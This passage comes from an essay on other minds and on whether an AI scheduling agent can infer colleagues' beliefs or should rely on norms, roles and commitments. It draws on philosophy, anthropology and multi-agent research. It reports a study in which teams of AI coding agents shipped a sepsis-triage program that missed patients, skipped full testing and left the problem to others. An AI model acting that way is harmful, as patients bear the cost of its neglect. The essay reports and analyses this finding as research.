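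Davidson extended the problem to belief. Whether someone accepts a sentence depends on what they take it to mean and on what they believe. An interpreter who knew either could work out the other, but starts out knowing neither. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is rational and has beliefs more or less like the interpreter's own. If a speaker says "Es regnet" whenever it rains nearby, the interpreter takes them to believe that it is raining, and can then work out what the words mean.

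Charity makes interpretation possible, but it also makes the result depend partly on the interpreter. In Davidson's example, a speaker calls emeralds blue. The interpreter can decide that she means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that she means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought that nothing in the world would settle the choice between these readings.

The same thing could happen in Ana's office. Suppose room B is larger, but Ana stands in room A and writes, "I'm in the big room." She may be using "the big room" as a name for room A, in which case she is right. Or she may mean the larger room and be wrong about which one that is. If she then suggests meeting in the big room tomorrow, both interpretations predict that she will go to room A. Showing her a floor plan would distinguish them, because only the second interpretation predicts that she would change what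 she calls the rooms. This case is underdetermined for now, but more evidence could settle it. Davidson makes the stronger claim that some choices between interpretations would remain open even with all the evidence.

He didn't find this alarming. An object's temperature is a different number in Fahrenheit and in centigrade, but nobody doubts that it has a temperature, and he thought rival interpretations were also different ways of describing the same facts. This is a good reply for Quine's rabbits but a less convincing one for the emeralds, because the choice of interpretation, unlike the choice of temperature scale, affects whether someone counts as having made a mistake. The scheduling agent is trying to determine whether Ana has made one.

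Still, Davidson thought that people can know other minds. In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) rejects the traditional picture in which people start with their own thoughts, move on to the external world and only then reach other people. He argues that thinking requires a concept of objective truth, and that only creatures who communicate with others can have this concept. On this view, Ben could not have had a mind of his own to generalise from unless he already understood someone else. Davidson calls the basic situation triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. For example, Ben and Ana can both look at the locked door of room B and notice each other's reactions.

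An agent that receives only text is missing a side of this triangle. It reads Ana's description of the door but never responds to the door itself. Room sensors and a calendar would supply a little of what is missing. Charity also works differently for a machine. When Ben fills gaps in his evidence about Ana with his own standards of what is reasonable, she probably shares those standards. The agent's standards come from its training data and its designers, and may differ from those of everyone on the team.

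### Seeing what someone feels

Several philosophers reject the sceptic's first premise, that Ben never observes Ana's thoughts or feelings. Max Scheler wrote in 1913 that people are directly acquainted with another person's joy in their laughter and with their shame in their blushing. More recent philosophers, including John McDowell, Joel Krueger, Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi, hold that people can perceive at least some of what others think and feel.

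One difficulty is that people can be deceived. If Ana can fake a headache, it may seem that Ben only ever sees behaviour, which might or might not have pain behind it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains it, McDowell's answer distinguishes two situations. Ben perceives that Ana is in pain when her grimace expresses pain, but only seems to perceive it when she is pretending. He may be unable to tell which situation he is in, but that doesn't mean he perceives only behaviour when her pain is real.

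Fred Dretske made a more modest claim. Just as someone can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat, Ben can see that Ana is annoyed without seeing her annoyance, provided she would not look that way to him unless she were annoyed. People who know her well are more likely to meet this condition.

Gallagher and Zahavi put more weight on interaction. They argue that infants respond differently to people and to objects from early on, and that children later understand actions through the situations they share with others. Once children have language, conversation and narrative add to this understanding. On this account, we understand other people mostly by engaging with them in a common world, and only occasionally by working out hidden causes.

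Critics call this "the myth of the given mind", according to *The Need for a Common Ground* (Pafla, Hancock and colleagues, 2024). Gallagher accepts that complex unconscious processes make such perception possible, and that past interactions and cultural norms shape it. A critic can reply that these processes are still inference. Whether they are called inference hardly matters to someone building an agent, since the agent needs some process to recognise annoyance from a frown.

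A more serious limitation is that defenders of direct perception don't claim that every mental state is visible. Their examples are mostly pain, grief, anger and joy. A belief that the meeting is in room A has no particular look. They have a good case that some mental states are visible, but these are mostly not the ones the scheduling agent needs to know about.

An agent that sees only text could use this reply to some extent. A message like "wrong room AGAIN" expresses annoyance about as openly as a scowl does. Dretske wrote about seeing, but his condition also applies to reading, because what matters is that Ana would not write like that unless she were annoyed. However, people can revise a message before they send it, and a written "fine" may be cheerful or furious. A colleague who has worked with Ana for years might know which, but an agent that has read only a few of her messages would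 be guessing.

The agent could also reply to Ana and see what she does next. Pafla and colleagues want designers to rely on this kind of interaction. They argue that people and machines should negotiate what they are referring to, and that a machine's theory of mind should emerge from these exchanges instead of being defined in advance. In Ana's office, the negotiation might settle what "the big room" refers to. Pafla and colleagues suggest studying this approach with cooperative games such as the card game Hanabi, but they report no experiment that tests it.

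### Societies that describe minds as opaque

Anthropologists report that people in many Pacific societies say it is impossible, or at least extremely difficult, to know what others think or feel. Robbins and Rumsey (2008), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, call this the doctrine of the opacity of other minds. If everyone coordinated by reading minds, one might expect people everywhere to say that they do. Robbins and Rumsey ask whether people could cooperate without reading minds, and write that many people in the Pacific appear to answer yes, at least in how they talk about their lives.

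The qualification about talk matters because the same reports support two different conclusions. The stronger is that these societies manage without mindreading, so theory of mind is not a universal basis for cooperation. The weaker is that people there infer each other's thoughts as people do elsewhere, but have rules against saying so.

Robbins and Rumsey allow for the weaker reading in their article. They accept that the capacity to infer mental states may be common to all humans and play a part in communication everywhere, but point out that societies could still differ in how much prominence they give it and whether they let people acknowledge it openly. Stasch (2008), in *Knowing minds is a matter of authority*, connects the opacity statements of the Korowai of New Guinea with politics. If claiming to know someone's mind is a way of claiming authority over them, a person could have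 good reasons to deny having such knowledge, whatever they privately guessed.

*Opacity of other minds, empathy and 'mindreading' in Samoa* (Mayer, 2012) reviews reports from ten societies, including one outside the Pacific, the Tzotzil Maya of southern Mexico. Mayer suspects that the observations are less exotic than they first appear, and adds that one could even argue people need a theory of mind precisely because it is hard to know what others think.

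The weaker reading seems more likely. What people say about mindreading is poor evidence of whether they do it, just as a rule against gossip is poor evidence that people know nothing about their neighbours. The doctrine also doesn't measure how accurately people guess what others think, so it cannot show that minds are harder to know in one place than another.

This view does give designers a reason to be careful about what an agent says, because it may be rude to state something the agent is allowed to infer. If Ana wrongly thinks a meeting is in room A, the agent can tell her what she needs to know by saying "The meeting is in room B." Saying "You seem to think the meeting is in room A" makes a claim about her mind, which in some places could be offensive even if it were true.

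### How accurately do people read each other?

Tests such as the false-belief task have a right answer because researchers wrote the story. The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues instead looked for a way to score guesses about real thoughts. In the usual procedure, researchers film two people having a conversation. One of them later watches the recording and notes what they had been thinking or feeling at particular moments. Someone else watches the same recording and guesses what the person was thinking or feeling at those moments. The closer the guesses are to the notes, the higher the score, which measures what Ickes called empathic accuracy.

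*Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) reviews research on mindreading and finds only limited evidence that some people are consistently more accurate than others. How well a guesser judges whether someone feels good or bad depends on how expressive that person is. How well the two know each other often explains more than the guesser's ability does. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to depend on the pair of people involved, which is a problem for anyone hoping to give an agent a general mindreading skill.

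The method also treats people's reports of their own thoughts as the correct answers. Philosophers have long disputed how reliable such reports are, and some think that people partly interpret themselves the way they interpret others. If Ana says afterwards that she was going for coffee, she may be remembering her reason, or she may be giving the most sensible explanation of why she was in room A.

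### Mindreading as a kind of agreement

Apperly and colleagues think these difficulties call for a different idea of good mindreading. Most psychologists take it to mean accurately identifying someone's mental states. Apperly and colleagues argue that this is unachievable in practice, for two reasons drawn from Davidson's theory.

One argument is that knowing what someone believes could take infinitely many observations. In the original false-belief test, a boy called Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and his mother moves it to a green one while he is away. Nearly everyone past early childhood says that Maxi thinks it is still in the blue cupboard. But he might know that his mother prefers to keep food in the green one, or he might believe that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. To rule out every such possibility, an observer would have to see all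 the consequences of his belief. In practice, people see very little and fill in the rest with background assumptions.

The other reason is that people are not fully rational. If someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no consistent ranking fits all three choices. An observer has to decide which choice was a mistake, and cannot do so just by assuming the person is rational. Apperly and colleagues note that Bayesian models face both problems and have so far succeeded only in simple scenarios that tightly restrict the possible beliefs and desires.

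The argument about infinite observations may prove too much, because it also applies to physics. Physicists can't rule out that gravity will work differently in the future, but they still measure some things more accurately than others. Chomsky made a similar objection to Quine. The argument does show that evidence about behaviour always needs background assumptions, and that people who start from different assumptions can reach different conclusions without reasoning badly.

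To explain how people agree about Maxi, Apperly and colleagues propose that a mindreader first rules out what is impossible, as when a reader of *Anna Karenina* knows that Anna has no views on smartphones. The mindreader then picks the most appropriate of the few plausible thoughts that come to mind. Past interactions shape both what comes to mind and what seems appropriate, because people who talk and act together come to think of similar things in similar situations. The mindreader succeeds by reaching roughly the conclusion that a group of people, including the person in question, would reach if they had enough time to discuss it. Mindreading is therefore a form of coordination, and it is "asynchronous" because someone who has learned it can do it alone.

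They compare this to choosing a present. Bruno needs a birthday gift for Tulip, the head of his department. He is confident she would like a wine-tasting class best, but he buys opera tickets because drawing attention to her taste for alcohol could be awkward in an office where some colleagues don't drink. He needs to know both what Tulip likes and what others, including Tulip, will consider suitable.

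In one study, a sentence of context changed how people interpreted a picture. Participants saw a man with his daughter and chose the best description of his state of mind. Without any context, 60 per cent said that he was focused on what she was saying and 20 per cent that he was worried about news he was about to give her. When a sentence explained that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother, 20 per cent chose the first description and 80 per cent the second. Each condition had only 20 people, so the exact percentages are imprecise. A further study found that older and younger adults favoured different interpretations.

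The account is meant to explain why some people are better at understanding other minds than others. Almost all adults have the concept of a false belief, so having it can't explain the differences. Language ability and general mental control don't fully explain them either. Yet the differences last, with early and later scores correlating at 0.40 across 76 studies that followed children over time. Apperly and colleagues suggest that people differ in their social experience, how flexibly they can switch assumptions, and how well they can anticipate what others would think.

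Their best evidence comes from a test that uses nine stories by young adults from varied backgrounds about social situations that mattered to them. The writers, rather than the researchers, decided which interpretations were correct. The 2,612 adolescents and adults who took the test did better on stories by people who resembled them in demographic characteristics and in traits such as those associated with autism. But resemblance affected the best performers least, which fits the idea that skilled mindreaders can adopt assumptions other than their own.

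But agreement is an awkward standard for the scheduling agent. Suppose the whole team thinks of Ana as absent-minded and would conclude, after discussion, that she has gone to the wrong room. If she is getting coffee, an agent that agreed with them would send her a pointless message. Apperly and colleagues can reply that Ana's view counts too, and they acknowledge that a group's agreement may be invalid for the person it is about. But then the standard depends heavily on what Ana herself would say. They also accept that the best assumptions may depend on the purpose, so assumptions that work for predicting someone may be wrong for blaming them. An agent that only has to predict where Ana will go can check its guesses against where she goes, whatever the team thinks.

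### Are machines worse off than people?

These arguments support only some of the four senses of "impenetrable". The traditional problem of other minds establishes that beliefs are hidden, though direct-perception theorists have a fair case that some mental states are not. Only Quine's argument supports real indeterminacy, and it needs a premise about behaviour that many philosophers reject. If he was right, his conclusion would apply to human observers as much as to machines, and people plainly coordinate anyway. None of the arguments shows that minds are impenetrable in the last sense, in which an agent knows everyone's mind and still doesn't know what to do.

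The strongest case against artificial agents rests on underdetermination. Davidson's principle of charity and the 2026 account both imply that an observer fills gaps in the evidence with assumptions, and that this works well when the observed party shares them. Ben and Ana share many assumptions because the people around them corrected them in similar ways. A scheduling agent wasn't brought up like this and may have no experience of being in a physical place, so it may share fewer of their assumptions.

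This is a difference of degree. A new colleague from another country has some of the same trouble, and usually gets better with time. Comparing their view with simulation theory, Apperly and colleagues write that people "need not be similar, only coordinated". If so, an agent's lack of a human body matters less than Mill's argument suggests, as long as the agent can learn which assumptions a particular group makes. They also suggest that neural networks might generate plausible interpretations and more formal methods might choose among them. Training on human writing may well give an agent many common assumptions, but Ana's team may not share all of them.

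An agent should therefore be less confident about people who differ from those it learned from. How much it could learn about them from further observation depends on what can be inferred about beliefs and preferences from behaviour without making assumptions about how people choose.

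## The case for norms, roles and public commitments instead

Ana's team usually gets six people into one room because they all check the calendar, without anyone considering what the others think. Supporters of the third position think this is normal and that groups coordinate mainly through things any member can observe, such as an established practice, a job title or a promise. They argue that an artificial agent should learn those and focus less on what Ana believes. This approach is attractive if behaviour reveals as little about beliefs as the sceptics argue, but less so if norms are just as hard to infer.

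### Focal points and conventions

In the restaurant problem, two diners who know each other's preferences perfectly still have no reason to choose Luigi's over Fabio's. The economist Thomas Schelling showed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often solve such problems anyway. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Most picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. When he asked people to match a partner by saying "heads" or "tails", 36 out of 42 said heads. These were informal surveys, but later experiments found the same thing.

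Schelling called an option like this a focal point. It need not be better than the others, as long as it stands out to everyone involved. If Luigi's is next door to the office and Fabio's is across town, both diners will probably go to Luigi's.

People do think about their partners a little when they do this. Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1994) asked participants to name any flower, and about a third said "rose". When they paid participants for matching a partner's answer, about two thirds said it. So the paid participants did consider what their partner would say, but they needed only a rough idea of what anyone would think of first.

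A solution that works once can become a habit. Lewis's example was the town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone system used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both people rang back, both would find the line busy, and if both waited, the call would not resume. Residents settled on having the original caller ring back. Lewis called this a convention, a regular way of solving a recurring coordination problem. Everyone follows it because they expect the others to, and everyone prefers to follow it as long as the others do. He also required all this to be common knowledge, so that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

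Going to the room shown in the calendar is a convention of this kind. It saves the scheduling agent a lot of work, because the agent can use one regularity to predict where six people will go. Without it, the agent might have to consider what each person expects the others to do.

### How groups make people predictable

The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki argues in *Mindshaping* (2013) that conventions are one of several ways groups train their members to be predictable. He starts from the sceptics' point that many combinations of beliefs and desires fit any piece of behaviour. Working out the right combination during a conversation would be slow and unreliable, yet people predict one another quickly and fairly well. Zawidzki attributes this success to the training, in which children imitate adults, adults teach children, and everyone puts pressure on people who step out of line. People also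 describe themselves to others and then try to live up to the description. If Ana tells the team that she is always punctual, she gains another reason to be on time.

Zawidzki calls all this mindshaping. He thinks people can attribute beliefs successfully only because mindshaping has already made them alike.

Experiments on imitation give some support. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and small children how to get a reward out of a box, including some steps that achieved nothing. When the box was transparent and these steps were visibly useless, the chimpanzees mostly left them out but the children kept copying them. Members of a species that copy even pointless actions will end up behaving alike.

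One objection is that imitating or teaching someone already requires an understanding of what they are trying to do. Zawidzki replies that it is enough to see which goal an action serves and whether the action is a sensible way to reach it, without attributing any hidden belief. That seems plausible for infants but is less convincing for adults, who often correct each other with remarks like "you think it's in room A, but it moved".

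The theory suggests that a scheduling agent would learn to fit in partly through training by the group. Language models go through something like mindshaping when they learn from human writing and from people's ratings of their answers. But Ana's team did not do that training, and its members may correct the agent much less often than they would a new colleague.

### What a message commits its sender to

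Computer scientists faced a version of this dispute in the 1990s, when they needed to define what a message from one software agent to another means. They borrowed from philosophy the idea of a speech act, an action performed with words, such as promising, requesting or informing. The first widely used agent language, KQML, came out of a research programme funded by the US defence agency DARPA. The standards body FIPA then produced a more formal one. Both languages defined messages by the mental states of the agents involved.

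In FIPA's language, agent *i* may inform agent *j* that *p* only if this condition holds:

B*ᵢ* *p* ∧ ¬B*ᵢ*(Bif*ⱼ* *p* ∨ Uif*ⱼ* *p*)

The first part means that *i* believes *p*. The second means that *i* does not believe that *j* already has a view on *p*, either a firm one (Bif) or a leaning either way (Uif). The purpose of the message is to get *j* to believe *p*. So when the scheduling agent tells Ben's software assistant that the meeting is in room B, the agent complies with the standard only if it believes this and doesn't think the assistant already has a view on it.

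Michael Wooldridge pointed out in 1998 that nobody could check whether an agent complied with the standard. A tester would have to show that a program believed what it sent, and there was no accepted way to say what an arbitrary program believes. Munindar Singh made a related objection the same year. If different companies build the agents, no company can look inside the others' programs, so an agent that lies breaks the standard without anyone being able to prove it. Singh thought the meaning of a message should depend on its public effects.

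His alternative was the commitment, a publicly recorded obligation of one party to another. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, write it as C(x, y, r, u), which means that x commits to y that if r happens, x will bring about u. Suppose Ana tells Ben, who chairs the meeting, that she will present the budget if he sends her the figures in time. The scheduling agent records:

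C(Ana, Ben, figures sent by 9:00, budget presented in room B at 10:00)

The commitment can then go several ways:

| Time | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Ana makes the offer | Created, but nothing is due yet |
| Thursday, 8:40 | Ben sends the figures | Ana now owes Ben the presentation |
| Thursday, 9:55 | Ana walks into room A | Still owed, not violated |
| Thursday, 10:00 | Ana starts presenting in room B | Discharged |
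| Thursday, 10:00 (alternative) | Ana is not in room B | Violated |

If Ben had not sent the figures by nine, the commitment would have lapsed and Ana would have owed nothing. Anyone with access to the messages and the room could work out the commitment's status at each point without knowing what Ana or Ben thought. Dam and colleagues propose that a violation should create a second commitment as a remedy, such as reassigning the task or passing it to a human. Ana, for example, might then owe Ben a written summary by noon.

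The 9:55 row shows the limits of this approach. The record establishes what Ana is obliged to do but does not predict whether she will do it. The agent could post "Budget presentation, room B, 10:00" to the whole team, which would correct a mistake without saying anything about her mind. But if reminders annoy people, the agent still has to decide whether this one is worth sending, which depends on how likely she is to be mistaken.

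An agent that relies on commitments also has to recognize when someone has made one. In one of Dam and colleagues' examples, a team lead tells a coding agent "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours", and a language model turns this into a formal commitment. That sentence is easy to interpret, but "I should be able to look at it tomorrow" might be a promise or a polite way of avoiding one, and the agent has to work out which the speaker meant. This is Davidson's problem of interpretation again, though the agent can now show the lead the commitment it has recorded and let them correct it. Dam and colleagues have built the core of their individual agents but have not yet implemented or tested collaboration through commitments.

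The newer Agent2Agent protocol, in line with Singh's position, does not rely on access to other agents' minds. Google released it in April 2025 and then handed it to the Linux Foundation. Its documentation describes the agents it connects as opaque, meaning they work together without sharing their internal reasoning, plans or tools. Each agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how to reach it. A request can become a task with a status the client can see, such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed. Part of the motive is commercial, since companies want their agents to cooperate without revealing how those agents work.

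However, a status is weaker than a commitment. If an agent reports that it is working on a task, the client knows that the agent has started, but not whether it owes a result by noon or what it owes if it fails. The protocol dropped the beliefs that the 1990s standards relied on but did not add the obligations that Singh wanted in their place.

### Learning how things are done here

Team members never explicitly commit to most of what their team expects of them. For example, nobody on Ana's team has promised not to eat lunch in meetings. A norm is a shared rule of behaviour that members expect one another to follow and may enforce. Several researchers now want AI systems to learn norms directly.

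Joel Leibo and colleagues gave one version of this case in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). They argue that people often decide what to do by asking, in effect, what someone like them does in a situation like this, rather than by calculating which action would best satisfy their preferences. People answer by completing the pattern from what they have seen before. The answer differs between an office and a family dinner, and it changes over time as people approve of some behaviour and punish other behaviour. A scheduling agent built on this idea would base its action on what a good assistant does when a team member is in the wrong place at 9:55.

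In her talk *Alignment is social* (2025), the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that AI developers should align their systems with the changing norms of human societies, instead of extracting people's preferences and building them in, as they have been doing. A fixed document such as a constitution is not enough, because norms will change. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell say AI systems need "normative competence", the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust accordingly. They also want AI systems to help enforce norms, which is more controversial. Many teams that would accept an assistant that learns not to interrupt would not accept one that reprimands them for being late.

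*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that this is urgent because, as agents take over people's jobs, those that don't recognize norms could erode the informal understandings that social order depends on.

Two recent tests suggest that learning norms is hard for current models. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts an AI newcomer into a simulated community, such as the customers of a café, with one hidden norm for everyone. The norm might govern which door people leave by or what shape the queue takes. The norms are arbitrary so that a model cannot recall them from its training. The newcomer has its own errand, and anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new errands without breaking the norm.

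The best model, Claude Opus 5, managed this in 55.3 per cent of trials, although it completed nearly all of the errands. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0 per cent, but its score rose to 90.7 per cent when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norms rather than following them. People reached 88 per cent, though this overstates typical human performance because it counts only the best human performance on each norm.

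The models learned mainly from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and almost nothing from seeing others behave acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that broke this supposed rule, but gave up the belief only after being penalised itself. Human participants said they relied mostly on watching others, or on both watching others and their own experience.

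*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested a newcomer to a community of language models that discuss exam questions and share their reasoning only with those who follow a hidden style rule, such as including a certain symbol. A newcomer with only a memory of past discussions did badly. Adding several components for inferring norms helped, including one that used theory of mind to estimate what each member believed the norm to be, but results varied a lot with the type of norm and the model. When members also had harmless quirks, the newcomer copied those too. In one case, the real norm was to include one symbol, but the newcomer concluded that it also had to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

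Children also copy useless actions, but Wynn and colleagues point out that they do so because they infer that the actions are norms, and that they copy less when they have another explanation or when copying has a downside. The models kept copying even when the researchers penalised it.

These results weaken the claim that agents can observe norms directly. An agent can observe behaviour and sanctions, and a norm is a hypothesis about them. Li and colleagues treat the norm mathematically as a hidden part of the situation, much as Bayesian theory of mind treats a belief. Several norms can fit the same behaviour, just as several beliefs can fit Ana's walk. Norms do have two advantages. One norm covers everybody, so evidence from all six team members bears on it, and people can write it down. The jump from 44.0 to 90.7 per cent suggests that a team which wants its agent to follow a norm should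 usually tell the agent what the norm is.

### Roles as summaries

Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues (2025), in *TOMA*, offer a compromise between modelling minds and relying on norms. They accept that agents need theory of mind, but think an agent working with people for months will collect more beliefs about them than it can use. In their view, the agent should summarise these beliefs in abstractions such as trust, and can use roles and norms to judge when an abstraction applies.

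Their example is an artificial doctor, A, that works on a diagnosis with a human doctor, D. The agent knows that D is a doctor and that the two of them are collaborating on a medical case. It also has this rule:

B_A(Doctor(D) ∧ MedicalCollaboration(A, D) → Trust(A, D))

Agent A believes that if D is a doctor and they are working together on a case, then A trusts D. The agent uses this rule to conclude that it trusts her, without a record of her past decisions. The rule would not apply if they were rival bidders at an auction. The agent also models D's trust in it, which might depend on whether it communicates well and is good at its job, as well as whether it is a doctor. Under another rule, the agent stops trusting D if she makes critical mistakes.

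For the scheduling agent, "presenter" could work as this kind of summary. If the calendar lists Ana as the presenter, the agent can assume that she wants to be at the meeting, that she has probably checked the room, and that the others expect her. The role would also change the earlier calculation about her walk to room A by providing the prior that was missing from the Bayesian model, because a presenter is unlikely to skip the start for a coffee.

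A summary may discard the detail that matters. In one worked example in *TOMA*, the two doctors disagree and the agent knows that the patient does not trust D. Under one norm, the agent should argue when diagnoses conflict. But its high trust in D, based partly on her experience, overrides the norm, so it accepts her diagnosis. A patient who distrusts a doctor may have held something back in the interview, so it seems the agent should have spoken up. Erdogan and colleagues acknowledge that abstractions can oversimplify. They illustrate their system with examples like this one and report no experiment.

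Experiments have also tested a different use of roles, settling who will act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that can kill if doctors miss it. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

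Teams tended to put cost ahead of patients more than a single agent did. With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for one agent. The gap was 35 or 36 points with two other models and slight with the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they saw that it was missing patients, they often treated this as somebody else's problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and first studied it in human bystanders at emergencies.

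The researchers then tried several remedies. Having the programmers review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling each one that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with permission to change any file, worked well with three of the five models and unevenly with the other two. The most reliable remedy was to name a lead and have the manager write a document setting out what safety required. On a second task, building a news recommender, that combination again worked best, though with one model it closed only part of the gap.

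It makes sense that one named lead did better than eight responsible programmers. When everyone is responsible, each agent still has to guess whether another will deal with the problem, and naming a lead removes that guesswork. A statistical analysis of the sepsis task fits this explanation. Across all five models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

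These teams had no human members. A human safety lead might lack the time or standing to overrule colleagues, and human colleagues might resent an artificial lead. The study by Srinivasan and colleagues shows that roles can help a team, but it did not test whether they help more than better theory of mind would.

### Do norms rest on beliefs anyway?

Critics of the third position have a strong objection. If people follow a norm because of what they think others do and expect, then the norm consists of beliefs, and an agent that relies on it still depends on what other people think.

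The leading definition of a social norm supports the critics. In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that enough people in a group know about and prefer to follow, provided they expect enough others to follow it and think enough others expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they don't. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) uses a similar pair of expectations, about what others do and what others think one ought to do. Ana's belief that her colleagues think she should be on time is a second-order belief. On Bicchieri's account, the norm of punctuality consists of many such beliefs and the preferences that depend on them. Lewis's conventions also require expectations and preferences.

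The third position can still hold, because the conditions that sustain a norm can differ from what someone needs to know to use it. A visitor to Britain can drive on the left without a view about any particular driver. The visitor only needs to expect that drivers in general will keep left, which the traffic constantly confirms. Bicchieri herself thinks that people often follow norms automatically, once something in the situation reminds them of the rule. The scheduling agent could likewise rely on the team's punctuality without considering what each member thinks about it.

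Relying on norms works less well when the beliefs behind them are wrong. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied 500 young married men in Riyadh when Saudi custom gave husbands the final say on whether their wives worked. In private, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. But about three quarters underestimated how many of the other men in the room agreed, even though they all came from the same neighbourhood.

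The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up to a job-matching service. About 32 per cent of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. A few months later, about 16 per cent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6 per cent of the other wives. The difference in how many wives had such a job was small and could have been due to chance.

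An agent that learned norms from behaviour in Riyadh would have learned that wives should stay at home, and acting on this would have reinforced the men's mistaken belief. An agent that modelled minds by watching behaviour would have made the same mistake as the men. Asking people privately and publishing the total helped. *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (Centre for Human Progress, 2026), which describes a research project on cooperation among agents, makes the related point that sanctions can enforce harmful practices as well as useful ones. The project therefore plans to judge the norms that agents settle on against separate standards of fairness.

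Adding AI to a group may also change the expectations that the group's norms depend on. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, had people play two games in groups of four. In the first, each player can keep their 20 tokens or put them in a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four players, so the group gains 1.6 but the giver gets back only 0.4. In the second, players choose how many of 20 hours to work on a joint project. The project pays everyone according to the lowest number anyone chose, so working hard is worthwhile only for a player who expects all the others to work hard too.

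None of the players in the main comparison could use AI. Half knew that nobody in their group could, while the other half knew that some members of their group might be using it. On average, players who knew others might be using AI put 7.39 tokens in the pot, about 22 per cent less than the 9.53 put in by the other half, and worked 10.40 hours, about 18 per cent less than the other half's 12.62. The researchers had predicted the drop in contributions but expected hours to rise, because they thought AI advice would help people see that everyone gains from working hard.

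Players' expectations also fell, though not the same ones in each game. In the first, players who knew that others might use AI thought the group would consider a smaller contribution appropriate (6.61 tokens compared with 8.64), but the amount they expected others to give hardly changed. In the second, they expected clearly less work from the others and also thought less work was appropriate. These are the two kinds of expectation in Bicchieri's definition, and the possibility of AI advice alone lowered at least one of them in each game. Players also stated in advance how much they would give or work for each level that the others might choose. With or without possible AI use, most said they would do more if the others did more, although in the first game this response was weaker among players who knew that others might use AI. This suggests that possible AI use mainly changed what players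 believed about the group and left their willingness to cooperate largely intact.

This was one experiment with about 160 people in the main comparison, who played each game only once, and the differences in contributions and hours were not far from what chance could produce. It also studied people who might take advice from AI, not AI agents that belong to the group. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* points the other way, as its subtitle states that behaviour, not identity, drives cooperation in mixed groups. The two may be compatible, since people go by their assumptions about AI users when they must act before seeing any behaviour, and can go by behaviour once they have a record of it. If so, people will probably be somewhat wary of a new scheduling agent at first, and its reliability should be easy to see.

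### When no norm fits

Norms come from the past, so they help least when something new happens. Suppose a water leak closes both meeting rooms at 9:50 while the calendar still shows room B. The team has no convention for this, and its precedents conflict. During a power cut last year everyone went to the café downstairs, and during a rail strike they met online. Because a new situation always resembles past ones in more than one way, as Lewis recognised, a precedent guides people only if they all think of the same one.

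*NormGym* tested a milder kind of novelty, in which the same norm applied in a place the newcomer had never seen. Claude Opus 5's score fell only from 55.3 to 51.3 per cent, but it already had a view about the norm and only had to apply it. The leak leaves the team with no norm to apply, so its members have to rely on whatever seems obvious. An artificial agent may find different things obvious than its human teammates do. Agents that learn to play games with copies of themselves often develop private conventions that fail with human partners.

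The scheduling agent can get round this by speaking to everyone at once. If it posts "Café downstairs, 10:05", the café becomes the focal point, whatever each person had in mind before, so the agent doesn't need to predict which precedent Ana would have thought of. Schelling noticed that a mediator with no power over anyone can settle a dispute in the same way, by making a suggestion that both sides hear.

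The agent still needs to choose a good place, and no norm covers that choice. The budget may be confidential, which would rule out the café, and Ben may have hoped for somewhere quiet. When no rule applies, people sometimes ask, "What if everybody did that?" Sydney Levine, one of the two researchers leading the Centre for Human Progress project, studied this method with a story about a new fishing hook that does no harm if a few people use it but empties the lake if many do. Participants thought it less acceptable to use the hook when more people in the story wanted to. Another approach, contractualism, ties right and wrong to what the people affected could agree to. To apply either method, the agent would need some idea of what the people around it want, and it would have to infer much of that from what they have said and done.

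## Can beliefs and preferences be recovered from behaviour?

Some limits on inferring beliefs and preferences from behaviour are mathematical, and Ana's walk to room A shows the main one.

Suppose that attending the meeting is worth 10 to Ana and that coffee, available only in room A, is worth c. She gives probability p to the meeting being in room A and 1 − p to its being in room B. She can then expect 10p + c from going to A and 10(1 − p) from going to B, so she goes to A if

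10p + c > 10(1 − p)

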